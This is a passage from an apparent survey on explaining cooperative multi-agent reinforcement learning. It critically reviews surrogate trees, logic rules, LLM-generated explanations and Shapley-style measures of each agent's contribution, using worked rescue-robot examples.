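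4. Draw a training sample from the whole collection, favoring states in which a bad action would be costly, and fit a new tree.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The weight of a state in step 4 is

$$\tilde l(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$, and the second term is its expected return after the worst possible action. If these are 10 and 9, the weight is 1. If they are 10 and 2, the weight is 8, so the state is eight times as likely to enter the sample as in the first case.

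The first three steps treat the agent as a black box, but they require a simulator and a policy that can be queried. Step 4 also requires the agent's value estimates.

The correction is clearly worthwhile if the tree will replace the agent, but less clearly so if the goal is only to understand the agent. A small tree has few tests, and the correction uses some of them on states that the agent never visits.

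### Arguments among soccer players

*MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) is an early surrogate method for teams. It needs only recorded trajectories, with no value estimates, simulator or queries, and it omits the correction step. But a person has to supply the candidate rules, which Kazhdan and colleagues call arguments.

The main test was RoboCup Takeaway, a simulated soccer game in which three learning "takers" try to win the ball from four "keepers" with hand-written behavior. Each argument recommends an action to one taker under some condition, such as tackling if it is the taker closest to the ball holder. Other arguments recommend marking a keeper who is open, far from all the takers, or nearest to a particular taker by distance or angle. Writing these out for every taker and keeper gives 51 arguments.

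Two arguments conflict if they recommend different actions to the same taker or the same action to different takers. The method handles coordination through the second kind of conflict. For example, "taker 1 should mark keeper 3" conflicts with "taker 2 should mark keeper 3", so the model of each taker also includes arguments about its teammates. The higher-ranked argument wins a conflict, and the surrogate takes the action recommended by the argument that remains.

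The algorithm derives the ranks from the recorded games. At each step, it finds the arguments whose conditions hold and checks which of them agree with the taker's actual choice. Each agreeing argument gets one win over each disagreeing one. The algorithm ignores win counts below a chosen threshold, and where the remaining counts don't settle the order, it uses a default order that the user entered beforehand. Part of the final ranking may therefore reflect the user's assumptions, and a higher threshold makes that part larger.

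The top-ranked argument for all three takers was to tackle when closest to the ball holder. Taker 1's next four arguments concerned keepers 2 and 3, taker 2's all concerned keeper 3, and taker 3's all concerned keeper 4. Kazhdan and colleagues read this as a possible strategy in which one taker goes for the ball while the other two spread out and prevent passes.

Over 1,000 episodes, the surrogates matched the takers' choices 86%, 68% and 84% of the time. The paper gives no figure for how often all three matched at once, and it doesn't test whether people understand the game better after reading the arguments. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work that combines the two fields, calls the lack of user studies a crucial gap.

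### Trees grown with the teammates in mind

Milani and colleagues first applied VIPER to one agent at a time while the trained networks controlled all the others, a version they call IVIPER. Each tree learns to work with teammates that behave like the original agents, but once trees have replaced the whole team, its teammates no longer do.

The second algorithm, MAVIPER, grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before adding a test to one agent's tree, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded state and discards the states in which too few trees would choose correctly, on the reasoning that one agent's correct action is of little use if its partners choose wrongly. It also changes the weights by averaging the harm from a bad action over the actions that teammates might take.

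Milani and colleagues tested the trees in three small games. In one, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which is the real one. Against a range of opponents, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77% of episodes, compared with 33% for IVIPER's defenders and 24% for trees fitted once to recordings of the networks. The trees suggest that MAVIPER did better because each of its defenders relied mainly on the position of one target, usually a different one from its partner's, while both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real target.

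As with the timetable for the tanks, good performance is weak evidence that the trees describe the original agents. Milani and colleagues point out that a tree can outscore its network, because they compare performance rather than behavior. That suits their purpose, which is to deploy the trees. But the trees might be misleading as explanations if they divide the targets in a way that the networks don't. Discarding the states in which several trees go wrong may also improve teamwork but reduce fidelity, since the trees already imitate the networks badly in those states.

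Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, added a bound on how much return the trees can lose. Their method groups an agent's observations by action values, so two observations belong together if the same actions look good in both, even when the scenes look different. It then builds a tree that separates the groups. The agents' trees grow in turn, and the method recalculates the action values each time to allow for the other agents' current trees. The theorem is

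$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal T^L)\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\log_2(L+1)-1}}\;n\,Q_{\max}\right)$$

$J$ is the expected return, $\pi^*$ is the original joint policy, and $\mathcal T^L$ is the set of trees with at most $L$ leaves each. There are $n$ agents, $Q_{\max}$ is the largest absolute action value, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the action values within a group differ. The $O$ notation omits a constant, so the formula shows how the possible loss grows with the size of the team but doesn't give a number for a particular team. The paper's discussion of the experiments contradicts this formula by multiplying $\epsilon$ by the logarithm instead of dividing by it. Adding leaves should reduce $\epsilon$ in either version, but the logarithm itself lowers the possible loss only in the first.

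The experiments measured reward in chasing games set in a maze. RGMDT was the only method that completed the task with two agents when each tree had two leaves, and the only one that completed it with three agents when each tree had four. When Chen and colleagues removed the step that takes the other agents' trees into account, the mean reward fell from 42 to 16 and the agents failed to complete the task.

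RGMDT's tests use weighted sums of several features. When the researchers replaced them with a standard tree algorithm that tests one feature at a time, the reward fell to 26 and the team failed again. The weighted sums perform better but are harder to read. "Is 0.6 times the distance to the target minus 0.3 times the robot's speed greater than 1.2?" is harder to follow than "Is the target less than three cells away?", so a tree with four leaves may be harder to understand than its size suggests.

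MAVIPER and RGMDT work with various learning algorithms, but both need value estimates from the original training, so neither is fully model-agnostic. RGMDT's bound also covers only return, so in the three-hills game a surrogate team could send every agent to the wrong hill without reducing the return.

### From one agent's fidelity to the team's

Suppose a team has five agents and each surrogate picks the same action as its agent in 95% of steps. If the errors are independent, all five match in $0.95^5\approx 0.77$, or 77%, of steps. A run of 20 steps contains 100 individual choices, and all of them match in only $0.95^{100}\approx 0.006$, or 0.6%, of runs. Joint fidelity over a whole run requires surrogates that are almost perfect:

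| Match for each agent | All five agents, one step | All five agents, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

The surrogates' errors may not be independent. If each surrogate matches its agent 95% of the time, the joint match in a single step can range from 75%, if no two surrogates ever err in the same step, to 95%, if they always err together. The match over whole runs could range from zero to 95%.

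Errors probably cluster, because agents in the same scene face the same unusual situation. The surrogates would then reproduce more runs in full than the table indicates, but they would fail together when, for example, a robot breaks down, which is when a developer is likely to need an explanation most.

If the surrogates for the three soccer takers erred independently, all three would match their takers in 0.86 × 0.68 × 0.84, or about 49%, of the recorded steps. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 38% to 68%, so at least one surrogate chose differently from its taker in at least 32% of steps. Yet when the surrogates replaced all three takers, they won the ball almost as fast, with episodes lasting 10.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for the original team.

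Many mismatches are harmless, because a robot can reach the same cell by going north then east or east then north, and it can often make up for a wasted step. The 0.6% figure still counts any run with such a mismatch as a failure. These mismatches matter little to someone who wants to know which robot usually clears the obstacle.

Mismatches between surrogates and the agents they imitate matter more when the agents' actions have to fit together. Suppose two ground robots have to lift an obstacle in the same step. If one surrogate starts a step late and the other doesn't wait, the obstacle doesn't move. When two robots approach a narrow aisle from opposite ends, either could go first, but if one surrogate enters when the agent it imitates would have waited, the surrogates cause a collision that the real team avoids.

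Mismatches also weaken any claim that something never happens. Five trees may show no robot ever blocking the emergency exit, but the real robots might block it in the 5% of steps that the trees get wrong. Small trees are especially likely to miss rare behavior, because adding a test that corrects only a few records barely improves the overall fit. A user would learn more from separate match rates for the steps in which robots share a task or come close to each other than from one average over all steps.

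### Logic rules for two warehouse robots

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, dated July 2026, again requires only the lowest level of access. The method needs recorded states and actions and a set of predicates that a person chooses, but no value estimates. Inductive logic programming searches for general rules that account for examples. Here each example describes one recorded step and lists the predicates that were true, the action the agent took and the actions it didn't take. A program called ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules that yields the action taken and none of the others.

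In the warehouse test, two robots fetch requested shelves, take them to delivery points and bring them back. The grid has 32 shelves, two of which are requested at any time. Each robot sees three cells in every direction and can go forward, turn left, turn right or load. The load action also puts a shelf down. The predicates describe what the robot is carrying and the direction and distance of requested shelves, delivery points and the other robot.

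One rule for the first robot is to go forward if it is carrying nothing and there is a requested shelf at most one cell to the north. The listed predicates don't include which way the robot is facing, so the rule makes sense only if "north" means straight ahead. Another rule is to turn right when carrying a requested shelf with a delivery point to the east. Some rules are harder to interpret, such as the one to go forward when the robot is carrying a requested shelf and the other robot is anywhere in view to the east. That could be a right of way the robots have learned or a coincidence in the records.

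The researchers propose four measures for such rules. The first, activation rate, is the share of an action's occurrences that the rules also yield:

$$\alpha(a)=\frac{\text{steps in which the robot took } a \text{ and the rules yield } a}{\text{steps in which the robot took } a}$$

During training, the rate for the whole rule set rose from about 8% to almost 30% for both robots. The researchers conclude that the explanations become more accurate as training goes on. They may be right, but the rate is weaker evidence of fidelity than it seems, for two reasons.

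First, the activation rate doesn't penalize wrong answers. Suppose a robot goes forward in 60 of 100 steps and the rules yield "forward" in 18 of those 60. The rate is 30%, whether the rules also yield "forward" in none of the other 40 steps or in all of them. A rule set that yields all four actions in every state would have a rate of 100% for each action and explain nothing. At best, the rate is an upper limit on fidelity, because rules can't single out the right action more often than they yield it.

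The second is that the rate for the whole rule set is not clearly a share of steps. The paper defines it as the sum of the rates for the individual actions, or alternatively for the individual rules, although these two sums can differ and either can exceed 100%. The "almost 30%" could mean several things:

- If it is the sum over the four actions, the average rate per action is about 7.5%, and the rules yield the robot's actual action in at most 30% of steps.
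- If the researchers pooled all the steps, the rules yield the actual action in almost 30% of them.
- If they averaged the four rates, the share of steps depends on how often each action occurs, and the figure doesn't reveal it.

Under the first two readings, the rules yield the robot's actual action in at most 30% of steps, while picking one of the four actions at random would match it in 25%. This comparison may be unfair to the rules, since they might yield no action in most states and be right nearly every time they do yield one. Readers can't check this because the paper doesn't report how often the robot takes an action when the rules yield it. If each robot's rules yield the right action in 30% of steps and the errors are independent, both robots' rules are right at the same time in only 9% of steps.

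The low rate is also puzzling because the stated aim is to find rules that fit every example, and such rules would yield the right action in all the records they came from. Either ILASP left most of the examples unexplained, or the researchers measured the rate on other records that the rules fit badly.

The rates for single actions are more useful. The rate for loading rose a lot during training, while those for moving and turning hardly changed. According to the researchers, this is because loading has one unambiguous effect, whereas a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns. Rules learned in the small warehouse also kept a high rate for loading in larger warehouses and in ones with fewer requested shelves. The rules for loading therefore seem to describe a more stable pattern than the rules for movement.

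Feature coverage is the share of the rules' conditions that use a given feature. The paper prints ten rules for the first robot, which contain 24 conditions, excluding numerical limits on distance. Ten concern what the robot is carrying (42%), eight the requested shelves (33%), three the delivery points and three the other robot (12.5% each). Each condition counts equally, regardless of how often its rule applies.

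The researchers also randomized the values in one predicate at a time and recalculated the activation rate. The rate fell most when they changed what the robot carries or where the requested shelves are, and least when they changed the other robot's position. They suggest that users who want fewer features could drop the predicate for the other robot. This would be a serious loss in an explanation of a team, because no other predicate lets a rule mention the teammate. The small effect of the other robot's position may mean that the two robots hardly coordinate, or that their coordination lies in behavior the rules miss.

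The other two measures compare rule sets, either for two agents or for one agent at different points in training. Syntactic distance compares how the rules are written. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the sets of conditions under which two rule sets yield action $a$, the distance is

$$\lambda(a)=1-\frac{|B_1\cap B_2|}{|B_1\cup B_2|}$$

It is 0 for identical rules and 1 for rules with nothing in common. It is also very strict, since it treats "a requested shelf at most one cell ahead" and "a requested shelf at most two cells ahead" as completely different conditions. Semantic distance applies the same formula to the actions that two rule sets yield in the same state and averages the result over many states. If one set yields "forward" and the other yields both "forward" and "left", they share one of two actions, so the distance in that state is 0.5.

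The syntactic distance between the two warehouse robots' rules did not fall much during training, but the semantic distance fell for every action except turning right. The researchers interpret this as the robots' policies becoming more alike, which they expected of agents that work together. In another game, where two agents defend a landmark against an adversary, the defenders' rules differed from each other nearly as much as from the adversary's, probably because each defender covered a different landmark. Agents that work well together can therefore have similar or different rules, depending on whether the task calls for similar or different roles. Both measures compare the surrogates rather than the agents themselves, so if the rules miss most of what the robots do, the robots may be much more or much less alike than their rules.

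### When a language model writes the explanation

Long rule lists and deep trees are hard to read, so some researchers have a language model turn them into prose. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, did this for a rescue team of a medic who heals victims and an engineer who clears rubble. They fitted a decision tree to recorded behavior and took the path of tests that led to one action. They gave GPT-4 this path, a description of the task and some examples, and asked it for a short explanation. The explanation covers only one decision, but the tree it is based on is a global surrogate.

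In a study with 32 people, participants found these texts more helpful than sentences made from fixed templates, and they didn't prefer explanations by a human expert. The texts can still be wrong, because errors can enter when the tree imitates the agent and again when the language model describes the tree. Zhang and colleagues measured only the second kind of error, by counting false statements and unfounded assumptions in 30 explanations. GPT-4 produced significantly fewer when it had the tree's path than when it had five sample state-action pairs or no information about the agent's behavior. The authors acknowledge that the tree only approximates the agent's reasoning, but they don't report how closely it does so.

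A low error count can also result from vague writing. When explaining an agent that always went north, GPT-4 made fewer factual errors without behavioral information than with the five samples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to more cautious claims, which also made the explanations less useful.

The prose can add claims that a path through a tree can't show, because the path consists of some tests and an action. In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrote that the medic had moved east to get closer to an unexplored room, which suggested that it was "prioritizing exploration of unknown areas". Saying that the medic has a priority is a claim about how it behaves in many situations.

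The user then asked why the medic had not considered a victim in another room. GPT-4 answered that either the victim was missing from the medic's observation or the medic had not taken the victim into account, possibly because of a flaw. The instructions had encouraged this answer by stating that information missing from the path might not matter to the agent. But a feature can also be missing because the tree was too small to include it or because another feature carried the same information. In those cases, a developer might look for a flaw in the medic that exists only in the tree.

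As with saliency maps, explanations of a team's behavior can also include unsupported claims about cooperation. Suppose the medic's path contains the test "rubble in this room" and ends in the action "stay". A language model may well write that the medic is waiting for the engineer. That claim would be justified only if the medic behaved differently when no engineer was available. Models newer than GPT-4 probably make fewer factual mistakes, but they can't recover information that the tree left out.

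A simulator can provide that kind of evidence. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) connects language models to a driving simulator instead of a tree. Its method, AXIS, lets the language model rerun a scene with a vehicle removed, a vehicle added, or a vehicle behaving differently from a certain moment on. The model drafts an explanation after each rerun, for up to ten rounds. In one scene, vehicle 0 changed lanes as vehicle 1 merged into its path. When the simulator removed vehicle 1, vehicle 0 no longer needed to avoid anything, which is experimental evidence that vehicle 1 caused the lane change.

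Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations. For all five models, the average correctness score was between 8% and 18% higher with AXIS than for explanations written without a simulator. Claude also used each explanation to choose a vehicle's next action from four options. AXIS improved Claude's accuracy for two of the models and reduced it for the other three, but all but one of these changes were small relative to the margin of error.

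The comparison also favored AXIS because Gyevnár and colleagues reported its draft with the best combined preference and correctness score from all the rounds, whereas the version without a simulator had a single attempt. A user would receive the final draft, which may not be the best one.

AXIS explains single events, so it isn't a global method. Gyevnár and colleagues mention a global method, SysLLM, in which a language model summarizes an agent's behavior from a collection of trajectories. However, it covers single agents, and its developers tested it only in simple grid worlds. For a team, researchers could use a surrogate to find a general claim, such as that the medic waits for the engineer, and then test it by removing the engineer from many different simulated states to see whether the medic still waits. None of these papers tries this combination. It would take far more reruns than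 explaining one lane change, and someone would have to decide which states to test.

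## Measuring how much each agent contributes

A surrogate can show when the aerial robot rescues the victim, but not how much worse the team would do without that robot. Developers may want to know this to find a robot that adds nothing or to decide which one most needs a backup. Since the whole team receives a single reward, the records don't show how much each robot contributed to it. Most methods therefore remove or disturb an agent and measure the effect on the reward.

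### Dividing five points among three robots

Suppose rescuing the victim is worth 3 points, removing the obstacle 1 and putting out the fire 1. To keep the example simple, ignore the order of the tasks, so that any robot can always reach the fire. Each possible team then has a fixed score:

| Robots present | Tasks completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| Any one robot | Fire | 1 |
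| Both ground robots | Obstacle, fire | 2 |
| Aerial robot and one ground robot | Victim, fire | 4 |
| All three | Victim, obstacle, fire | 5 |

One simple measure of a robot's contribution is how much the team's score drops without it. The score falls from 5 to 2 without the aerial robot and from 5 to 4 without one of the ground robots, so the contributions are 3, 1 and 1. These add up to 5 only by coincidence. Both ground robots get full credit for the obstacle, and no robot gets credit for the fire, because any remaining robot could put it out.

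The Shapley value solves this problem by considering what a robot adds to every possible team. The formula is the one SHAP uses, with agents in place of features. An equivalent form, easier to work out by hand, uses $N$ for the full team of $n$ agents and $v(S)$ for the score of team $S$:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula first averages what agent $i$ adds to teams of the same size, then averages over the sizes. The aerial robot adds 1 to an empty team, 3 to a team of one ground robot and 3 to a team of two, so its value is (1 + 3 + 3)/3 = 7/3. A ground robot adds 1 to an empty team, an average of 2 to a team of one (3 to the aerial robot and 1 to the other ground robot) and 1 to a team of the other two, so its value is (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 4/3.

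The three values add up to 5 and make sense for each task. The aerial robot gets 2 of the 3 points for the victim, and the ground robots get half a point each because either of them can help. The ground robots split the point for the obstacle, and all three robots share the point for the fire.

### What "absent" means

Computing these values for a trained team requires running it with robots missing. Because the policies were trained with three robots, researchers usually keep all three in place and substitute other actions for those of any robot treated as missing.

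Suppose the stand-ins wander about and always end up putting out the fire. The empty team now scores 1 instead of 0, while all the other scores stay the same because those teams put out the fire anyway. A robot that joins an empty team now adds nothing, so the aerial robot's value falls to (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2 and each ground robot's to (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1. The full team behaves as before, but the values now add up to 4, because Shapley values always add up to the score of the full team minus the score of a team made up entirely of stand-ins. A Shapley value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what "absent" means.

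*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) compared stand-ins that do nothing, act at random, or copy the action of a randomly chosen teammate who is present. It tested them in Harvest, a game in which six agents pick apples and a tree stops producing if they strip it bare. The values with motionless stand-ins differed from those with copying stand-ins by an average of 73.1 reward units. The whole team earned about 450 units, or 75 per agent, so the difference was about as large as an average agent's share.

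The values were lower with random stand-ins than with motionless ones. Heuillet and colleagues explain that random agents reduce the team's reward by hitting the edge of the map or stripping trees, and they conclude that doing nothing gives the most faithful values. But Shapley values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward of a team made up only of stand-ins, so they would be higher overall if random stand-ins earned less than motionless ones. The lower values suggest that the random agents picked some apples by accident, much like the stand-ins that put out the fire.

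Doing nothing isn't neutral either, because a robot that stops in a narrow aisle blocks everyone else. The definition of "absent" can also change what the Shapley values measure. Ruggeri and colleagues tested three antennas that served 4, 8 and 16 phones, and treated an absent antenna as switched off. The values closely followed the number of phones, because switching off a busy antenna harms more users. They therefore mainly reflect where the phones are, rather than how well each antenna has learned to tilt. If an absent antenna kept transmitting at its current angle, which is one of the actions available to the agents, the values would better reflect the learned behavior.

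### Sampling teams instead of trying them all

For each agent, the exact formula requires comparing every team without that agent to the same team with it. There are $2^{n-1}$ such teams, which is 16 for five agents and 524,288 for twenty. When the environment involves chance, each team also has to play many episodes. Heuillet and colleagues therefore draw a random sample of $M$ teams and play two episodes for each, one with agent $i$ and one with a stand-in:

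$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(r^{m}_{+i}-r^{m}_{-i}\bigr)$$

Here $r^m_{+i}$ and $r^m_{-i}$ are the team's rewards in the two episodes. The total is $2Mn$ episodes, which grows linearly with the number of agents instead of exponentially. With five agents and $M=1{,}000$, the calculation took 10,000 episodes and about ten hours on a six-core desktop processor.

The sample has to give each team size, rather than each team, the same chance. In the robot example, sampling all four teams without the aerial robot equally often would give that robot a value of (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5 instead of 7/3. Ruggeri and colleagues state the correct probabilities, while the 2021 paper describes the teams only as random.

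Heuillet and colleagues first tested the method on three predators chasing one prey, using five separately trained teams. The sampled values differed from values calculated over all possible teams by 5% on average. They then gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. The faster a predator was, the more often it caught the prey and the higher its value was. The sampling error was 8% for the two faster predators but 53% for the slowest, whose value was so close to zero that even a small error was a large percentage of it.

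The match with the number of catches is reassuring, but catches are an imperfect measure of contribution. A predator that drives the prey toward a teammate may contribute a lot without ever catching it. Shapley values would be unnecessary if contributions always matched catches, because counting catches would be enough.

The Harvest experiment is more convincing because it tested a prediction. Five of the six agents had similar values, while the sixth had a value near zero and seemed to wander around without picking apples. When Heuillet and colleagues removed it from the map, the team still earned about 450 units and the other agents' values hardly changed. Based on this result, a developer could deploy five agents instead of six.

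This method is global and model-agnostic. It needs a simulator and the agents' policies, but not their networks or value estimates. It gives only one number per agent, averaged over many episodes, and Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain a single episode or a particular action. They describe it as a way to get a first ranking of the agents.

### From one moment to an average

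Ruggeri and colleagues fill this gap by using their reruns to calculate an agent's Shapley value from a chosen state onward. In one chase, predator 0's value was close to zero from step 5 until the catch at about step 14, which was hard to see from the predators' paths. A developer might use this information to save energy by switching off agents that are no longer needed.

Just before the catch, the values of the other two predators also fell sharply, although one of them was about to catch the prey. Both were so close to the prey that if either had stopped, the other would probably have caught the prey or the prey would have run into one of them. A low value can therefore mean either that an agent is useless or that a teammate could replace it.

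Averaging these local values over time gives a global value, but it gives later rewards too much weight, because each local value covers all the rewards from that moment to the end of the episode. Suppose the robots rescue the victim at step 10 and put out the fire at step 20. The points for the victim count in the local values for the first 10 steps, and the point for the fire counts in all 20, so the fire gets twice the weight it should relative to the victim.

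Ruggeri and colleagues define the global value as an agent's expected contribution over a whole episode. To match that definition, they would have to average only the values from the starting states, which they leave for future work. The average they use is also global, but it measures how much an agent still has to contribute at a typical moment.

They compared these averages with each predator's share of catches and each antenna's share of phones, and found cosine similarities above 0.997. However, cosine similarity is a lenient measure for comparing sets of three positive numbers. If three predators made 50%, 30% and 20% of the catches, a method that gave all three the same value would still score 0.94.

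### A cheaper measure

Even with sampling, Shapley values are slow to compute if a developer wants to track them throughout training. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, propose a shortcut called Agent Importance. At every time step, they make one copy of the environment for each agent. In each copy, one agent does nothing for that step while the others act as usual. Agent Importance is the average loss of reward over $T$ steps:

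$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r^{t}-r^{t}_{-i}\bigr)$$

Ten agents require only ten extra simulated steps per time step, although there are 1,024 possible teams. But the copies use a lot of memory, and the researchers allowed up to 200 GB when testing larger teams.

Mahjoub and colleagues report a strong correlation between Agent Importance and true Shapley values in a foraging game and a robot warehouse, but note that the two are not mathematically equivalent. The rescue team shows how much they can differ. Suppose the aerial robot and ground robot 2 rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and the aerial robot puts out the fire. If ground robot 2 does nothing at the moment of the rescue, the team loses 3 points, since ground robot 1 has no time to take its place. Before dividing by $T$, Agent Importance is 3 + 1 = 4 for both the aerial robot and ground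 robot 2, and 1 for ground robot 1.

The Shapley values of the two ground robots are equal because either could have done the other's work. Agent Importance instead shows which robots took part when the team earned its rewards. It gives no credit for preparation, so a robot that moves out of a teammate's way in the warehouse gets none, because the reward comes only when the teammate delivers a shelf. Agent Importance is global when averaged over many steps and episodes, but its value for a single step is local and covers only that step's reward.

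Mahjoub and colleagues used the measure to investigate why the learning algorithm MAA2C had beaten the more recent MAPPO in the foraging game. The agents trained with MAA2C contributed more equally, which the researchers interpret as greater cooperation. Heuillet and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the nearly equal values in Harvest.

But equal contributions don't show that agents cooperate. Three agents that each climb a hill alone contribute equally without cooperating, while the rescue robots depend on each other and have unequal values. The table of team scores is better evidence of cooperation. The aerial robot and a ground robot score 1 each alone and 4 together, so working together must add something. The final Shapley values don't show this, but researchers who test every team could report the team scores without running more tests.

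### Learning whose actions can be random

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMAI, a method that trains a second set of agents to identify which agents' actions the team can do without at each moment. Each agent in the original team has a "masking agent", which receives the same observation and either lets the original agent act normally or replaces its action with a random one.

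The masking agents have two goals. The first is to keep the team's expected reward close to its original level:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \bigl|J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\theta})\bigr|$$

$J(\pi)$ is the original team's expected reward, estimated from 500 episodes, and $J(\pi^\theta)$ is its expected reward when the masking agents randomize some of its actions. The masking agents are trained to keep these two values close. They could do this perfectly by never randomizing an action, so they also receive a bonus for each action they randomize. After training, an agent counts as important at moments when its masking agent is unlikely to randomize its action.

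The researchers tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two soccer exercises and two navigation tasks. In a battle of 27 units against 30, it identified the units on the flanks as important because they spread out to surround the enemy. Records of which unit hit which would not have shown this. In one soccer exercise, it identified the player with the ball, then a teammate running to receive a pass, then the player with the best chance to score.

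To measure fidelity, Chen and colleagues randomized the action of the agent that EMAI rated most important at each step, then divided the change in reward by the change from randomizing the action of a randomly chosen agent. If a team's reward is normally 20, but falls to 17 when a randomly chosen agent acts randomly and to 14 when the top-rated agent does, the score is 6/3 = 2. A score of 1 is no better than chance. EMAI had the highest score in all seven tasks, between 11% and 118% above those of three other methods. The test favors EMAI somewhat because it uses the same interference that EMAI learns to apply.

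A second test instead added noise to the observations of the agent that each method rated highest. In the battle with 27 units, this reduced the team's reward by 1.41 with EMAI and by 0.35 to 0.48 with the other methods. The researchers also tried to improve the teams by replacing some of the top-rated agent's actions with ones recorded in successful episodes. In the soccer counter-attack, the reward rose by 1.44 with EMAI, while the change with the other methods was between −0.63 and +0.07.

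EMAI can rate an agent that harms the team as highly as one that helps it, because its objective uses the absolute difference in reward. If random actions would earn the team more reward than an agent's own actions, the objective still discourages the masking agent from masking that agent. Such an agent would have a negative Shapley value.

Interchangeable agents are another problem. Suppose the aerial robot and both ground robots are next to the victim. The rescue needs only one of the ground robots, so the masking agents can randomize either of them but not both. They might learn to always randomize the first, which would make it look unimportant and the second essential, even though the two are interchangeable. The Shapley value would give them equal importance.

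EMAI rates each agent at each time step, so its explanations are local. Its masking policies cover every state the team encounters, but they are neural networks that people can't read. Averaging the ratings over many episodes would give a global ranking of the agents, but the paper doesn't do this. EMAI requires a simulator to train the masking agents and the ability to query the original agents' policies, but not access to their weights or value estimates.

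*MAGIC-MASK* uses a similar idea but trains the masks together with the agents. Each agent has a mask network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. The agent follows its policy if the number is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise. The agents share the critical states they find so that others can explore elsewhere.

The paper describes the method as needing only observable trajectories, without access to the agents' internals. However, the method updates the agents' policies, and according to the appendix, explanation is part of training and not post-hoc. The method can't explain a team that someone else has already trained, so it is not model-agnostic in the usual sense. Its explanations are also local, because they concern particular states.

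The paper also contradicts itself on basic points. Its algorithm treats states with a mask value of at most 0.5 as critical and shares them, but the appendix defines critical states as those with values above the threshold. The main test randomizes actions in the critical states, and the paper first says that a larger drop in reward means a better explanation. In Pong, *MAGIC-MASK* had the largest drop, 15.1%, compared with 10.5% to 13.1% for other methods, but the paper later claims it had the smallest and treats that as a strength. The results are favorable by the first criterion, but they provide little evidence about teamwork in Pong because each agent played in its own copy of the game.

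### Effects on teammates without a reward

All these methods depend on a reward signal, which an outside auditor may not have. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead how an agent's action changes what its teammates are likely to do. They call their measure the Intended Cooperation Value. It works as follows:

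1. Take the actions that all agents chose at one time step and put them in a random order.
2. Apply the actions one at a time.
3. After each action, calculate how certain the agents later in the order are about what to do. Certainty is high if an agent strongly prefers one action and zero if it considers all of them equally likely.
4. Credit the agent that just acted with the change in certainty.
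5. Average these credits over all the time steps.

For an agent $j$ with the set of possible actions $A^j$, certainty in state $s$ is

$$\log|A^j|-H\bigl(\pi^j(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose a ground robot can move in four directions and considers them equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 2 bits and the certainty is 2 − 2 = 0. If the aerial robot then moves next to the victim, and the ground robot now chooses between only two directions with equal probability, the entropy falls to 1 bit. The aerial robot gets credit for 1 bit of certainty.

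Selmonaj and colleagues tested whether this certainty goes along with better prospects for the team. It did in a foraging game where three agents had to surround the same apple. When one agent moved next to an apple, the others became more certain about where to go, and their value estimates rose.

In a game of tag, greater certainty did not go with better prospects when the agents were opponents. When predators approached, the prey became more certain about what to do, presumably to flee, but its prospects got worse. The same could happen within a team. If a broken robot blocks a door, its teammates may become very certain that they should wait, and the broken robot would get credit for their certainty. The paper advises using knowledge of the task to interpret the results.

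The credits are local, but averaging them over many steps and episodes gives a global measure. The method needs no reward or value estimates, but it needs the probability that each policy assigns to every action. A deterministic policy would leave nothing to measure. The method also queries policies in states that may never occur, where some agents have moved and others haven't.

| | Scope | Access needed |
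|---|---|---|
| **Sampled Shapley values** (Heuillet and colleagues) | Global | Policies, simulator |
| **Shapley values from a chosen state** (Ruggeri and colleagues) | Local, or global by averaging | Policies, simulator that can start from any state |
| **Agent Importance** (Mahjoub and colleagues) | Global, from an average of single steps | Policies, simulator that can be copied at any step |
| **EMAI** (Chen and colleagues) | Local | Policies, simulator for training the masking agents |
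| ***MAGIC-MASK*** | Local | Control over the agents' training |
| **Intended Cooperation Value** (Selmonaj and colleagues) | Local, or global by averaging | States, action probabilities |

### Which language-model agent caused the failure

None of these methods works from recorded behavior alone. Some researchers try to identify the agent responsible for a failure from the log alone in teams of language-model agents, which usually communicate in text. Developers don't usually train the agents in such a team together, but the question of how to assign credit is much the same.

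*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as naming the agent that made the earliest "decisive error" and the step at which it occurred. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success.

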